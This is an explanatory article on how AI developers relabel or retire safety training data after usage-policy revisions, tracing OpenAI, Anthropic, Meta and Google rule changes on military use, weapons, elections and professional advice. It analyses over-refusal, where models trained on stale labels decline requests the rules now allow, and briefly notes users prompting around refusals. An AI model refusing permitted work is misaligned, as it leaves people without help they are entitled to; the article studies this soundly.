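# Relabeling and retiring safety training data after usage policy revisions

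## Usage policies, behavior rules and the data that trains a model to follow them

Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with their models. They revise these rules every year or so. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists 14 revisions since February 2021, four of them since the start of 2024. Some revisions loosen a rule and others tighten one. OpenAI says it updates its rules to keep them from being "overly restrictive" and to protect users better.

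When a revised usage policy takes effect, the model's behavior does not change with it. The model learned what to refuse and what to answer from safety training data, which consists of the prompts, responses, rankings and labels that a developer uses for this purpose after pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). People or other models produced that data under the rules in force at the time. When a rule changes, the developer has to find the data that no longer fits, correct or remove it, and train the model again. Developers disclose little about this work, so much of what outsiders can say about it rests on research papers and inference.

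### Rules for customers and rules for the model

A usage policy sets rules for people who use a model, and OpenAI warns that people who break its policies may lose access. A behavior specification contains the developer's rules for how the model itself should respond. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec describes the model, while the usage policies set out how people should use it. Anthropic's version is a constitution for its model Claude, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training.

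Usage policies and behavior rules overlap only in part. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans paying with a stolen card and opening a new account to get around a ban, and no training example could help a model enforce either rule. OpenAI uses the Spec to steer its models away from flattery, but a customer could not be banned for flattery. Other rules affect how a model should respond but depend on facts it usually cannot see. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval before using its services for national security. The model sees the conversation but usually not the contract, so it cannot tell from a question about trucks whether the customer has that approval. Anthropic may also sign contracts with government customers that tailor the restrictions, so the same request can be allowed for one customer and forbidden for another.

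The documents also change on separate schedules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a fifth on October 29, 2026. OpenAI revised its usage policies twice in that time.

### What enforces the rules

Four layers enforce a written rule. The first is the model's trained tendency to refuse or comply. The second is a set of separate classifiers, models that check prompts and responses and can block them. Anthropic calls its blocking layer real-time safeguards, and cautions that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. The third is the system prompt, text that the developer puts in front of every conversation. The fourth is action against accounts, from a warning to termination.

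A developer can change the last three in a day. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating the system prompt. Changing account enforcement requires new instructions for the people and programs that review accounts. A developer can switch off a classifier or move its threshold at once, and some recent designs can follow new rules without retraining. The guardrail in *LiSA* (2026) keeps its base model fixed and stores policies in a memory that its operators update from user reports, while the guard model in *BabelSafe* (2026) receives the rules as part of its input. But a classifier that learned an old rule from labeled examples has the same problem as the main model.

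Trained behavior takes longer to change, because the developer has to prepare data, train and test. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec for a date zero to three months in the future, and it names lagging training as one reason its models fall short of it. The gap has persisted. OpenAI admitted in its *Model Spec* (2025) that production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported the same words a year later.

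In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of cases and the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They attribute most of the difference to real improvement, but they expected some of it because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained.

Swapping the whole model is the one fast way to change trained behavior. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release, when automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. Such a rollback can only restore behavior that an earlier model had already learned.

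### The data and what training does with it

Safety training data comes in four main kinds.

- A demonstration pairs a prompt with an ideal response. The prompt asks for a threatening letter to a neighbor; the response is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
- A ranking puts several responses to one prompt in order. For the same request, the short refusal comes first, a refusal with a sermon attached comes second, and the letter itself comes last.
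- A grader's rules are instructions to a model that scores responses. One rule might read: "Does the response contain a short apology? Answer yes or no."
- An action sequence, or trajectory, records the steps of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent opens an invoice, checks it against the contract, asks a manager for approval and then pays.

Developers' own documents mention several kinds of training data. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to train competing models, and the ban covers labels, rankings, rubrics and trajectories. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses.

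Unlike the rest, action sequences need more than the right final result. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes multistep agent tasks in which safe completion also requires an approval and evidence that applies to the case. In a warehouse version, the starting model completed the task safely in 37 of 48 attempts. That number fell to 25 after training on the task alone and rose to 42 after safety training.

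Developers commonly train on this material in three stages, which *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes for a chatbot at OpenAI. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the demonstrated responses more likely. Next, the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Training raises the scores of responses that labelers preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the main model responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring responses more common.

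Once the reward model is trained, the rule exists as text only in the labelers' instructions. The model tends to score some kinds of answers above others, but it contains no record of why.

Graders' rules can enter at the last stage. Mu and colleagues broke a behavior rule into yes-or-no statements about a response, had a grader model estimate how likely each was to be true, and added the results to the reward:

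total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here each φ is a feature from the grader's estimates, such as the probability that the response contains an apology, and each w is its weight. The team labeled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. They pursued this approach partly because human safety data goes out of date as guidelines change, and relabeling it or collecting more costs time and money.

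### One request, from clause to refusal

Suppose a chatbot's developer bans military use in its usage policy, and an army officer asks the chatbot how many five-ton trucks it takes to move 40 tons of water and rations in one trip. The answer is eight. The wording below is invented, but the steps follow the process that Mu and colleagues describe.

1. The policy has a clause: "You may not use our services for military purposes."
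2. The developer's staff turn the clause into a rule for the model and a guideline for labelers: treat any request for help with a military operation as one to refuse. The sample guideline in the OpenAI paper has a scale from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement of inability earns a 7, each flaw such as judgmental language costs a point, and a response with disallowed content gets a 1.
3. A labeler receives the officer's question with two candidate responses. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" gets a 7. "Eight trucks, and take a spare" gets a 1. The refusal also goes into the fine-tuning set as a demonstration.
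4. Fine-tuning makes the refusal more likely, the reward model comes to score it above the calculation, and reinforcement learning strengthens the habit over many similar prompts.
5. The officer puts the question to the finished model and gets an apology.

Suppose the developer now deletes the clause, as OpenAI did in January 2024 with its ban on "military and warfare" uses. Only the first of the five steps changes. The guideline still marks military requests for refusal until someone rewrites it, and a rewrite affects only future labels. The old example keeps its 7 and its 1. The weights of the reward model and the main model are unchanged, so the officer still gets a refusal. Erasing the example from the dataset would not change a model that has already trained on it.

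The officer's example now has a stale label, one that was right under an earlier rule and is wrong under the current one. The same problem occurs outside chatbots. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an advertisement moderation system that has to challenge outdated labels in its own historical data after a policy change. Under the test Salas (2026) gives in *Change-Provenant Supervision*, an old example remains valid only if its output would still pass a check against the amended policy. Many examples near a changed rule do pass. If the officer had asked for help building a nerve agent, for instance, a refusal would be right under both the old rule and the new one. The policy delta is the set of cases whose correct label differs between two versions of a policy, and these are the cases that need repair.

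Relabeling means changing the label or ranking of an existing example to fit the current rule. Swapping the scores is enough to fix the officer's ranking, because the good answer was already among the candidates. The demonstration contains only an apology and no calculation, so someone has to regenerate it by writing a new response to the existing prompt. Action sequences will often need regenerating too. In one test in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, an approval changed which evidence the agent needed but not the file it had to produce, so a label on the file alone would have missed the change. Retiring an example means taking it out of future training while keeping it on record, which suits a case that the new rule leaves unclear.

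A developer could also leave the old examples in place and add new ones, a method that Salas calls naive append. This takes little effort, but the old refusals remain in the training data and conflict with the new answers. Examples that include the rule they follow are an exception. *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for training customer-service agents, attaches to each example the policy in force at the time. It neither discards nor rewrites old examples, since each is still a correct response to the policy it contains.

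### Two directions of error

After a developer loosens a rule, stale data makes the model decline requests that the current rules allow. This is called over-refusal, and the officer's apology is an example. When a developer tightens a rule, stale data makes the model comply with requests it should now refuse. For example, Anthropic bans mass automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin. If a developer adopted that ban for the first time but kept training on data that gives the highest score to a script for such a call, its model would go on writing the scripts.

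Classifiers and system prompts help much more with over-compliance after a rule is tightened than with over-refusal after a rule is loosened. A classifier can block the script on the day the ban takes effect, but it cannot answer the officer's question about the trucks. A system prompt can tell the model that military logistics is now allowed, but the model may still refuse because of its training, so the change may not take full effect until the model is retrained. Over-compliance is probably harder to notice, however, because people who get forbidden help have good reason not to report it, whereas the officer has reason to complain about a refusal.

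One revision can cause both errors. For example, a developer might split its ban on military use, permitting logistics but forbidding weapons work more strictly than before. Old refusals to answer questions about trucks would then be out of date, and so would old answers about drone parts that labelers approved because they took the questions to be a hobbyist's. Deleting every military refusal from the dataset would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

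## How the rules on military use, weapons and elections were rewritten, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, the first of several such rewrites. By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each changed their published rules more than once, and Meta and Google had loosened their positions on military work. To find out which training examples a revision affects, a developer has to compare the old and new wording clause by clause, because the public announcements omit some changes and describe others only in general terms.

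The changes fall into five types:

- A deletion removes a rule.
- A narrowing keeps a rule but applies it to fewer cases.
- An extension applies a rule to more cases.
- A merging gathers rules from several places into one.
- A clarification rewords a rule without changing what it allows, at least by the developer's account.

Deleting or narrowing a rule usually loosens a policy, and extending one tightens it. Merging or clarifying rules in principle leaves every correct label unchanged, though this is doubtful in several of the cases below.

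| Published | In force | Developer | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 10, 2024 | Same day | OpenAI | End of the ban on "military and warfare" | Deletion |
| Nov 4, 2024 | Same day | Meta | Exception to Llama's military ban for US national security users | Narrowing |
| Feb 4, 2025 | Same day | Google | End of the pledge not to pursue weapons | Deletion |
| Aug 15, 2025 | Sept 15, 2025 | Anthropic | Ban on campaigning and lobbying limited to deception, disruption and targeting | Narrowing |
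| | | | Longer list of weapons categories | Clarification, with some extension |
| | | | No more mention of marketing or distributing weapons | Deletion |
| | | | New wording on law enforcement | Clarification |
| Oct 29, 2025 | Same day | OpenAI | One set of rules for all products | Merging |
| Oct 8, 2026 | Nov 12, 2026 | Anthropic | End of the ban on personalized campaign targeting | Deletion |
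| | | | One section for rules on deceptive campaigns | Merging, with some extension |
| | | | Weapons ban that names software and components | Extension |
| Oct 21, 2026 | Nov 20, 2026 | OpenAI | Approval requirement for law enforcement uses | Extension |
| | | | Existing national security principles added to the policy | Merging |

Some edits fall outside these types because they concern only enforcement, which matters to customers but does not change the right answer to any prompt. As Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Anthropic used to act against an account if it learned of a violation, and since November 2026 it may act if it suspects one.

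### Military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared this text with its replacement, which barred users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The new text dropped the mention of the military but kept the weapons ban and slightly expanded its wording to include use as well as development.

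OpenAI wrote in its changelog that the rewritten policies were clearer and gave more guidance for particular services, but did not mention the military. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that are easy to remember and apply. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, and cited a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI meant the update to make discussions about such work possible.

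Felix declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, but confirmed that nobody, including the military, may use the services to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. By that standard, the army officer from the earlier example may ask how many trucks it takes to move water and rations. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, similarly read the change as allowing OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons development, narrowly defined. Suchman also thought it would be disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it.

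The new rule is harder to apply than the old one. A labeler can usually recognize a military request, but has to use judgment to decide whether it would contribute to harm. If the officer's trucks carried artillery shells instead of rations, two careful labelers might well disagree. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the military risks of language models, similarly criticized the new policy for emphasizing flexibility and compliance with the law, when the old one had clearly ruled out military uses.

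It is unknown how much the old ban affected OpenAI's models. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and by January 2024 some US military personnel appeared to be using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork. OpenAI may never have told its labelers to refuse requests just because they were military. If so, deleting the ban made few labels out of date.

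By October 2025 OpenAI had a separate rule banning use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The version in force since November 20, 2026 adds law enforcement to that clause. A new section also lets OpenAI exempt particular partners from certain restrictions, case by case. Each exemption covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. National security customers must preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI said this part of the update incorporated principles it already had.

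Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in June 2024 had no general ban on military use. Its nearest rule forbade tracking people without their consent and listed "battlefield management applications" as an example. The current policy keeps that example and extends the rule to cover a person's property and the analysis of data already collected. Both versions also provide for the tailored government contracts described earlier. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over the limits of such arrangements.

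Meta and Google made their changes in other kinds of documents. The license terms for Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, forbid military use. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and to contractors working with them. It argued that this would serve the security of the United States and its allies. The ban stayed in place for everyone else, so here too the right answer can depend on the customer.

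Google's AI Principles apply to the company's own work, not to its customers. From 2018, they listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped the list on February 4, 2025. Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The change did not by itself require Google's labelers to mark any answer differently.

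### Elections

Anthropic loosened its rules for political campaigns in two steps, from a near-total ban to a ban on deception. The starting point was a May 2024 revision, in force from June 6, which Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described as a prohibition on campaigning and lobbying. Customers could not use Claude to promote any "political candidate, party, issue or position", or to influence officials' decisions on legislation, even if the material was honest. A student who used Claude to write to a city council in favor of lower bus fares would have broken the rule.

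Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained why the company narrowed its ban on all campaigning. The company had considered a broad ban appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown, and it still took those risks seriously. But users had complained that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, 2025, the ban covered only uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The clause against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" was new, but the old ban had already covered the practice.

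The next revision deleted that clause and a vaguer ban on "systematic vote solicitation" that could undermine an election's integrity. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) said the changes refocused the elections section and that the company had refined its restrictions on political content in every version of the policy. The following table applies each version's wording to three requests and adds OpenAI's current rules for comparison.

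| Request | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, Sept 2025 | Anthropic, Nov 2026 | OpenAI, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest speech for a candidate to deliver | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A different letter to each voter, based on personal data and openly signed by the campaign | Banned | Banned | Allowed by the election rules | Banned |
| Automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

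The speech became permissible 14 months before the letters did. An example from early 2025 in which the model refuses to write the speech became outdated that September, while a refusal to write the letters stayed correct until November 2026. If a developer labeled both examples "political campaigning, refuse", it could not tell from the label when to change each one.

Despite the deletion, the surveillance section of Anthropic's policy, in force from November 2026, still forbids targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities or associations, including by analyzing data collected earlier. It exempts aggregated and anonymized analysis. A campaign that sorts voters by district therefore probably complies, but one that writes to people based on what they have posted online may still break the surveillance rules. A labeler who read only the elections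 section would sometimes give the wrong answer.

The same revision tightened other political rules. It created a section on deceptive campaigns, bringing together rules that Anthropic said had been scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The company had found that state-run media, government propagandists and private businesses were using Claude to run large numbers of fake accounts and invented news sites. It said its policy already prohibited all this. If so, the new section only merged existing rules.

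The new section is more specific than that account suggests. One clause forbids seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers with content that misrepresents its origin, and Rijo treats this as a new prohibition. A network of sites that pose as independent while repeating one another's claims would probably have broken the older rules on deception too. Requests for a small part of such a scheme are harder to judge. Someone might ask for ten accurate reviews of a product, each in a different style, to publish on ten sites that appear unrelated. A labeler working from the older rules might have approved that request.

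Press coverage described the revision as both tightening and loosening the election rules, and each description fits part of the text. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that Anthropic was tightening its election policy ahead of the US midterms, while Rijo emphasized that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalized targeting. Anthropic published the policy before the November 3 election but put it into force nine days afterward, so the old ban on targeting applied throughout the campaign. If Anthropic had released a model in October that was trained on the new rule, the model would have helped with requests that the policy still prohibited.

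Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found requests that break the election rules in about 0.002% of them, or no more than about five conversations. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, roughly 250 times as often. These figures don't measure how the model answered. Still, they suggest that if old refusals spread from banned campaign work to ordinary political questions, those refusals would affect far more people than the rule was aimed at.

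OpenAI did not change the wording of its own clause on elections. The versions of October 2025 and November 2026 both ban "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", where demobilization means discouraging people from voting. The newer version adds a link to the words "political campaigning", which OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as creating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may ask for help with a speech or slogan that someone will deliver, but they may not use the models to write segmented messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one, or to work out which voter should receive which message. OpenAI says the limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

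A labeler who had only the clause would probably mark a candidate's speech for refusal, while one who also had the definition would approve it. The help article doesn't show when it was first published, so it is unclear whether the definition narrowed the rule or stated what OpenAI had always meant. Either way, someone comparing only the two policies would find no change. The article also makes OpenAI's position on targeting differ from Anthropic's. A training example in which the model refuses to match messages to individual voters now fits OpenAI's policy but not Anthropic's election rules, which is a problem for anyone building a shared dataset of refusals.

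### Weapons

Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy had a single clause on weapons, which forbade customers to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons, explosives, dangerous materials and other systems designed to harm or kill people. The September 2025 version, preserved by the independent policy tracker ConductAtlas in *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, had four parts. The first kept most of the old clause. The others covered turning materials into weapons and delivering them, evading the legal controls on buying weapons, and developing powerful explosives or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last part also covered precursor materials for such weapons and modifications to avoid detection or defeat medical treatment.

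Most of these additions name things that the old clause already covered in general terms. The 2024 policy prohibited designing a nerve agent, for example, so refusals of such requests stayed correct. The revision also replaced "market, or distribute" with "illegally acquire". A licensed gun shop's request that Claude write an advertisement for hunting rifles would have violated the wording of the 2024 clause, but such advertising does not appear in the September 2025 weapons section. The revision loosened the rule for the shop while setting out stricter limits on mass-casualty weapons.

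Anthropic presented its August 2025 announcement as a summary of only some of the changes. It covered cybersecurity, political content, law enforcement and the requirements for high-risk consumer products, but did not mention weapons. News coverage such as *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* could therefore describe the looser political rules in the company's own words, but anyone who wanted to know what had changed on weapons had to compare the old and new policy texts.

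The November 2026 version is much longer. The main extensions in the text that Anthropic published are these:

- It forbids developing or operating software and components for weapons, with targeting, fire control and engagement as examples.
- It covers testing a weapon as well as designing or producing one.
- It forbids mounting weapons on drones, vehicles and other unmanned platforms, and includes ordinary hardware that someone has converted for the purpose.
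- It names the technology behind nuclear weapons, such as uranium enrichment, and changes to biological or chemical agents that would make them spread more easily or last longer in the environment.

For example, an engineer might ask for code that keeps a camera pointed at a moving object and calculates where a gun on the same mount should aim. The 2025 clause banned designing weapons but did not mention their software, while the current clause clearly covers this request. The published text doesn't settle whether the correct label changed, because that depends on the labelers' guidelines. If the guidelines already counted aiming software as part of a weapon, the old examples are still right and the new wording only makes the reason explicit. If they treated such requests as ordinary programming, the dataset contains helpful answers that the developer now has to find and replace.

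Anthropic says that most of the 2026 updates clarify existing rules, and that the revision draws on new patterns of misuse, including in weapons development, that it documented in a September threat report. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) covered that report as a sign of how hostile actors use commercial AI services despite their safeguards. Such cases could help a developer identify requests that its old rule failed to catch. However, Anthropic has a reason to say a rule already existed if customers have done what it forbids.

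Not all of the new weapons text is stricter. For weapons systems, the clause refers to their "weapons functionalities", which suggests that Claude may help with parts of a warship unrelated to its weapons, such as the air conditioning. The policy also now states that it does not categorically prohibit use by any industry, so a missile manufacturer may apparently ask for help with its payroll. Training a model to refuse anything connected with a weapons company would teach it a broader rule than the policy contains.

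OpenAI's weapons clause is identical in the two most recent versions. It bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", for conventional weapons as well as for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. The January 2024 wording did not include procurement. OpenAI does not list which restrictions it is willing to lift for approved partners, so the new section on exemptions could still affect how the clause applies to them, though not to other customers. It gives national security as an example of a field where it makes exceptions, and its conditions mention the use of force.

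### Changes that developers call clarifications

Developers often describe policy revisions as clearer wording, so a team that relies on those descriptions might miss changes that affect its training data. In its January 2024 changelog entry, for example, OpenAI described the removal of an entire ban as an improvement in clarity.

Law enforcement is a more difficult case. In June 2024 Anthropic forbade all official police use except back-office work and tasks such as finding missing persons. In August 2025 the company explained that these exceptions had made the rule hard to understand, and that its new language did not change "what is allowed or prohibited". The current policy instead lists forbidden purposes, such as decisions about whom to arrest, along with any application that impairs people's rights. By the letter of the 2024 text, a police department could not use Claude to write a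 public leaflet on bicycle theft, since that is hardly back-office work. The current text does not appear to forbid it.

Anthropic may well have allowed such leaflets all along, in which case its account is accurate and the new text describes its existing practice. But a labeler who followed the 2024 text literally would have marked the leaflet for refusal. So a clarification can reveal mistakes in a developer's data even when the developer's intentions haven't changed.

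### What the developers said about retraining

Anthropic's August 2025 post explains the new rules to customers but does not mention training data, relabeling or retraining. OpenAI's changelog entries and its spokesperson's January 2024 statements to The Intercept do not mention them either. Both companies' current policies mention training only in their restrictions on customers.

The lack of any mention of relabeling is weak evidence about what happened inside the companies, because a developer could relabel thousands of examples and have no reason to report it in a document for customers.

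One indirect sign is that in its 2026 election tests, Anthropic counted requests to create campaign content as legitimate, though its own policy had banned that content two years earlier. By 2026 at the latest, then, Anthropic was judging its models by the narrower rule. It has not said publicly whether the models met the new standard because it had corrected old examples, added new ones or trained on more general principles.

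Anthropic published its 2025 revision 31 days before it took effect and its 2026 revision 35 days before, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice in 2026. A data team that first sees the new wording on publication day would therefore have about a month to compare the clauses, correct the examples, and train and test a model before the old labels are officially wrong. The preparation time may be longer, because a policy team knows its own drafts well before the public does. OpenAI's January 2024 deletion came with no notice period.

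## Deciding whether a policy revision calls for new training data

The developer first has to decide whether a policy revision requires any change to the model. A data team has about a month between a rule's publication and the date it takes effect, so it doesn't have time to relabel examples that are still correct. Some revisions don't change the correct answer to any prompt. Others change what customers may do but concern rules that the model never enforced.

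Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its usage policy how it decides whether a policy revision calls for new training data. The following procedure is an inference from how the two companies divide work among their policies, behavior specifications and enforcement layers.

1. Does the revision change what is allowed, or only how the policy words it? The team writes requests on both sides of the changed clause, with several close to the line, and answers each under the old text and again under the new. Someone who drafted the rule checks the answers, because the wording alone can mislead. The output is a list of changed cases, a first draft of the policy delta. If the list is empty, the team files a note to that effect and stops.
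2. Did the model enforce the old rule, or did account reviewers? The team looks for the rule in labelers' guidelines, graders' rules, classifier settings, system prompts and reviewers' instructions. The output is an enforcement map, which shows the layers that acted on each changed case. If only account reviewers did, they need new instructions and the training data can stay as it is. A new prohibition has no old enforcement to trace, so the team decides which layer should enforce it from now on.
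3. Should the model now help, or is the use merely no longer grounds for a ban? The answer has to come from the behavior specification. OpenAI bans the use of its services for real-money gambling, for instance. If it dropped that ban, it might want its model to explain betting odds but still not to urge a user in debt to place another bet. The output is a target response for each case: help, help within limits, refuse, or undecided.
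4. Does the change apply to every customer? The output is a scope for each target response. A change for everyone can go into the training of the main model. A change for some customers belongs in a layer that the developer can set for each of them, such as a contract, a system prompt or a classifier. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which customers can apply for adjusted real-time safeguards.

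A changed case calls for new training data if the model should enforce the rule, the existing examples teach something other than the target response, and the change applies to everyone. The enforcement map is the least reliable of the four outputs, since a model may refuse things that no guideline prohibits. A developer can find those refusals only by testing the model.

### OpenAI's October 2025 revision on professional advice

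On October 29, 2025, OpenAI merged its rules for different products into one set. The new text barred tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* (Kang, 2025) reported that individuals could not use the company's products to provide any legal or medical advice. Many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions.

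OpenAI denied this. Karan Singhal, its head of health AI, wrote on X on November 3 that the clause was not a new change to the terms and that "Model behavior remains unchanged". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* quoted the post in full. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reported that OpenAI said it had not changed how GPT behaves but did not answer a question about the purpose of the new terms. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, called the clause "just a shift in liability". The law firm Baker Donelson took a similar view in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, which told businesses that users could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice.

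Singhal's post is good evidence of what OpenAI intended, but it doesn't compare the models' answers from before and after the revision, so it is weaker evidence of what the models did.

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether the rash on her ribs could be shingles. A startup's skin-care app sends the model the same question from a paying user, and no doctor reviews the reply. Only the startup has a duty to involve a professional, but the model receives nearly the same words both times. If it refused, the woman would lose a useful answer because of a duty that only the startup can fulfill.

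If Singhal was right about the terms, the procedure ends at the first question with an empty list. He could have been partly wrong, since merging policies can extend a clause written for one product to all of them. In that case the procedure would end at the third question, because the clause requires customers to involve a professional and the model's target response stays the same. A data team that relabeled based on the headlines would have turned good medical answers into refusals.

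The version in force since November 2026 is clearer about what the rule targets. It forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without a professional's involvement. It also forbids customers to state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. This addition might well call for new data, because the model can detect some violations without information about the customer's staff, such as a system prompt that tells it to introduce itself as a board-certified dermatologist. An old example in which the model complies with such a prompt may now have an outdated label.

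Anthropic's current policy similarly requires a qualified person to review medical or legal advice about an individual before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The policy exempts general information and internal drafts, so it gives a model no reason to refuse to draft a treatment plan for a doctor to check.

### Whether usage rules belong in the weights

The second and fourth questions assume that a developer can choose where to put a rule. In 2026 that choice became part of a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although the disputed rules were contract terms.

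According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

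Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defense, but considered current AI too unreliable to run them. In remarks quoted by the news site Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the Pentagon's request "simple" and "commonsense" and said no company would dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. Anthropic answered that it had never wanted a part in such decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas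 of use.

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Two courts have since ruled differently, under different statutes. The district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September, by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

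The District Court found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit", although Amodei's statement calls the two restrictions "safeguards", which could suggest they were trained into the model. Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If Anthropic had given in, it would have changed the contract first, and it would have needed new training data only if Claude Gov also refused the restricted work.

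Officials also objected to trained preferences. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC in March that the military could not accept a company with "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" (Outlook Business, *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*). Michael traced that preference to Claude's constitution. On a podcast that the news site Semafor quoted, he said he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had this "policy bias", though he had no objection if Boeing used it for commercial jets. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that he worried a guardrail or a refusal might interrupt the next military operation and leave people at risk.

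A developer might want usage rules in the weights because trained behavior stays with the model wherever it runs. Claude Gov is an example. Its monitoring can't block responses, and Anthropic can't read the risk scores it records. Once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. Anthropic then has to rely on the customer to honor the contract, whereas a trained refusal would still operate. Customers who build on a model usually write their own system prompts, and a customer who runs the model on its own machines can leave out a classifier, but neither can simply switch off a refusal in the weights. Even so, users sometimes get around refusals through prompting, and anyone who can retrain the weights can remove them.

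However, rules trained into a model's weights are slow to change, especially in government work. The District Court noted that Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone may use it in operations. Contract terms can change within days, and a developer can waive them for a single case. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to a red line if the Pentagon called them in real time. He took this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. A trained refusal would have served the Pentagon even worse, because no one could have waived it during a call.

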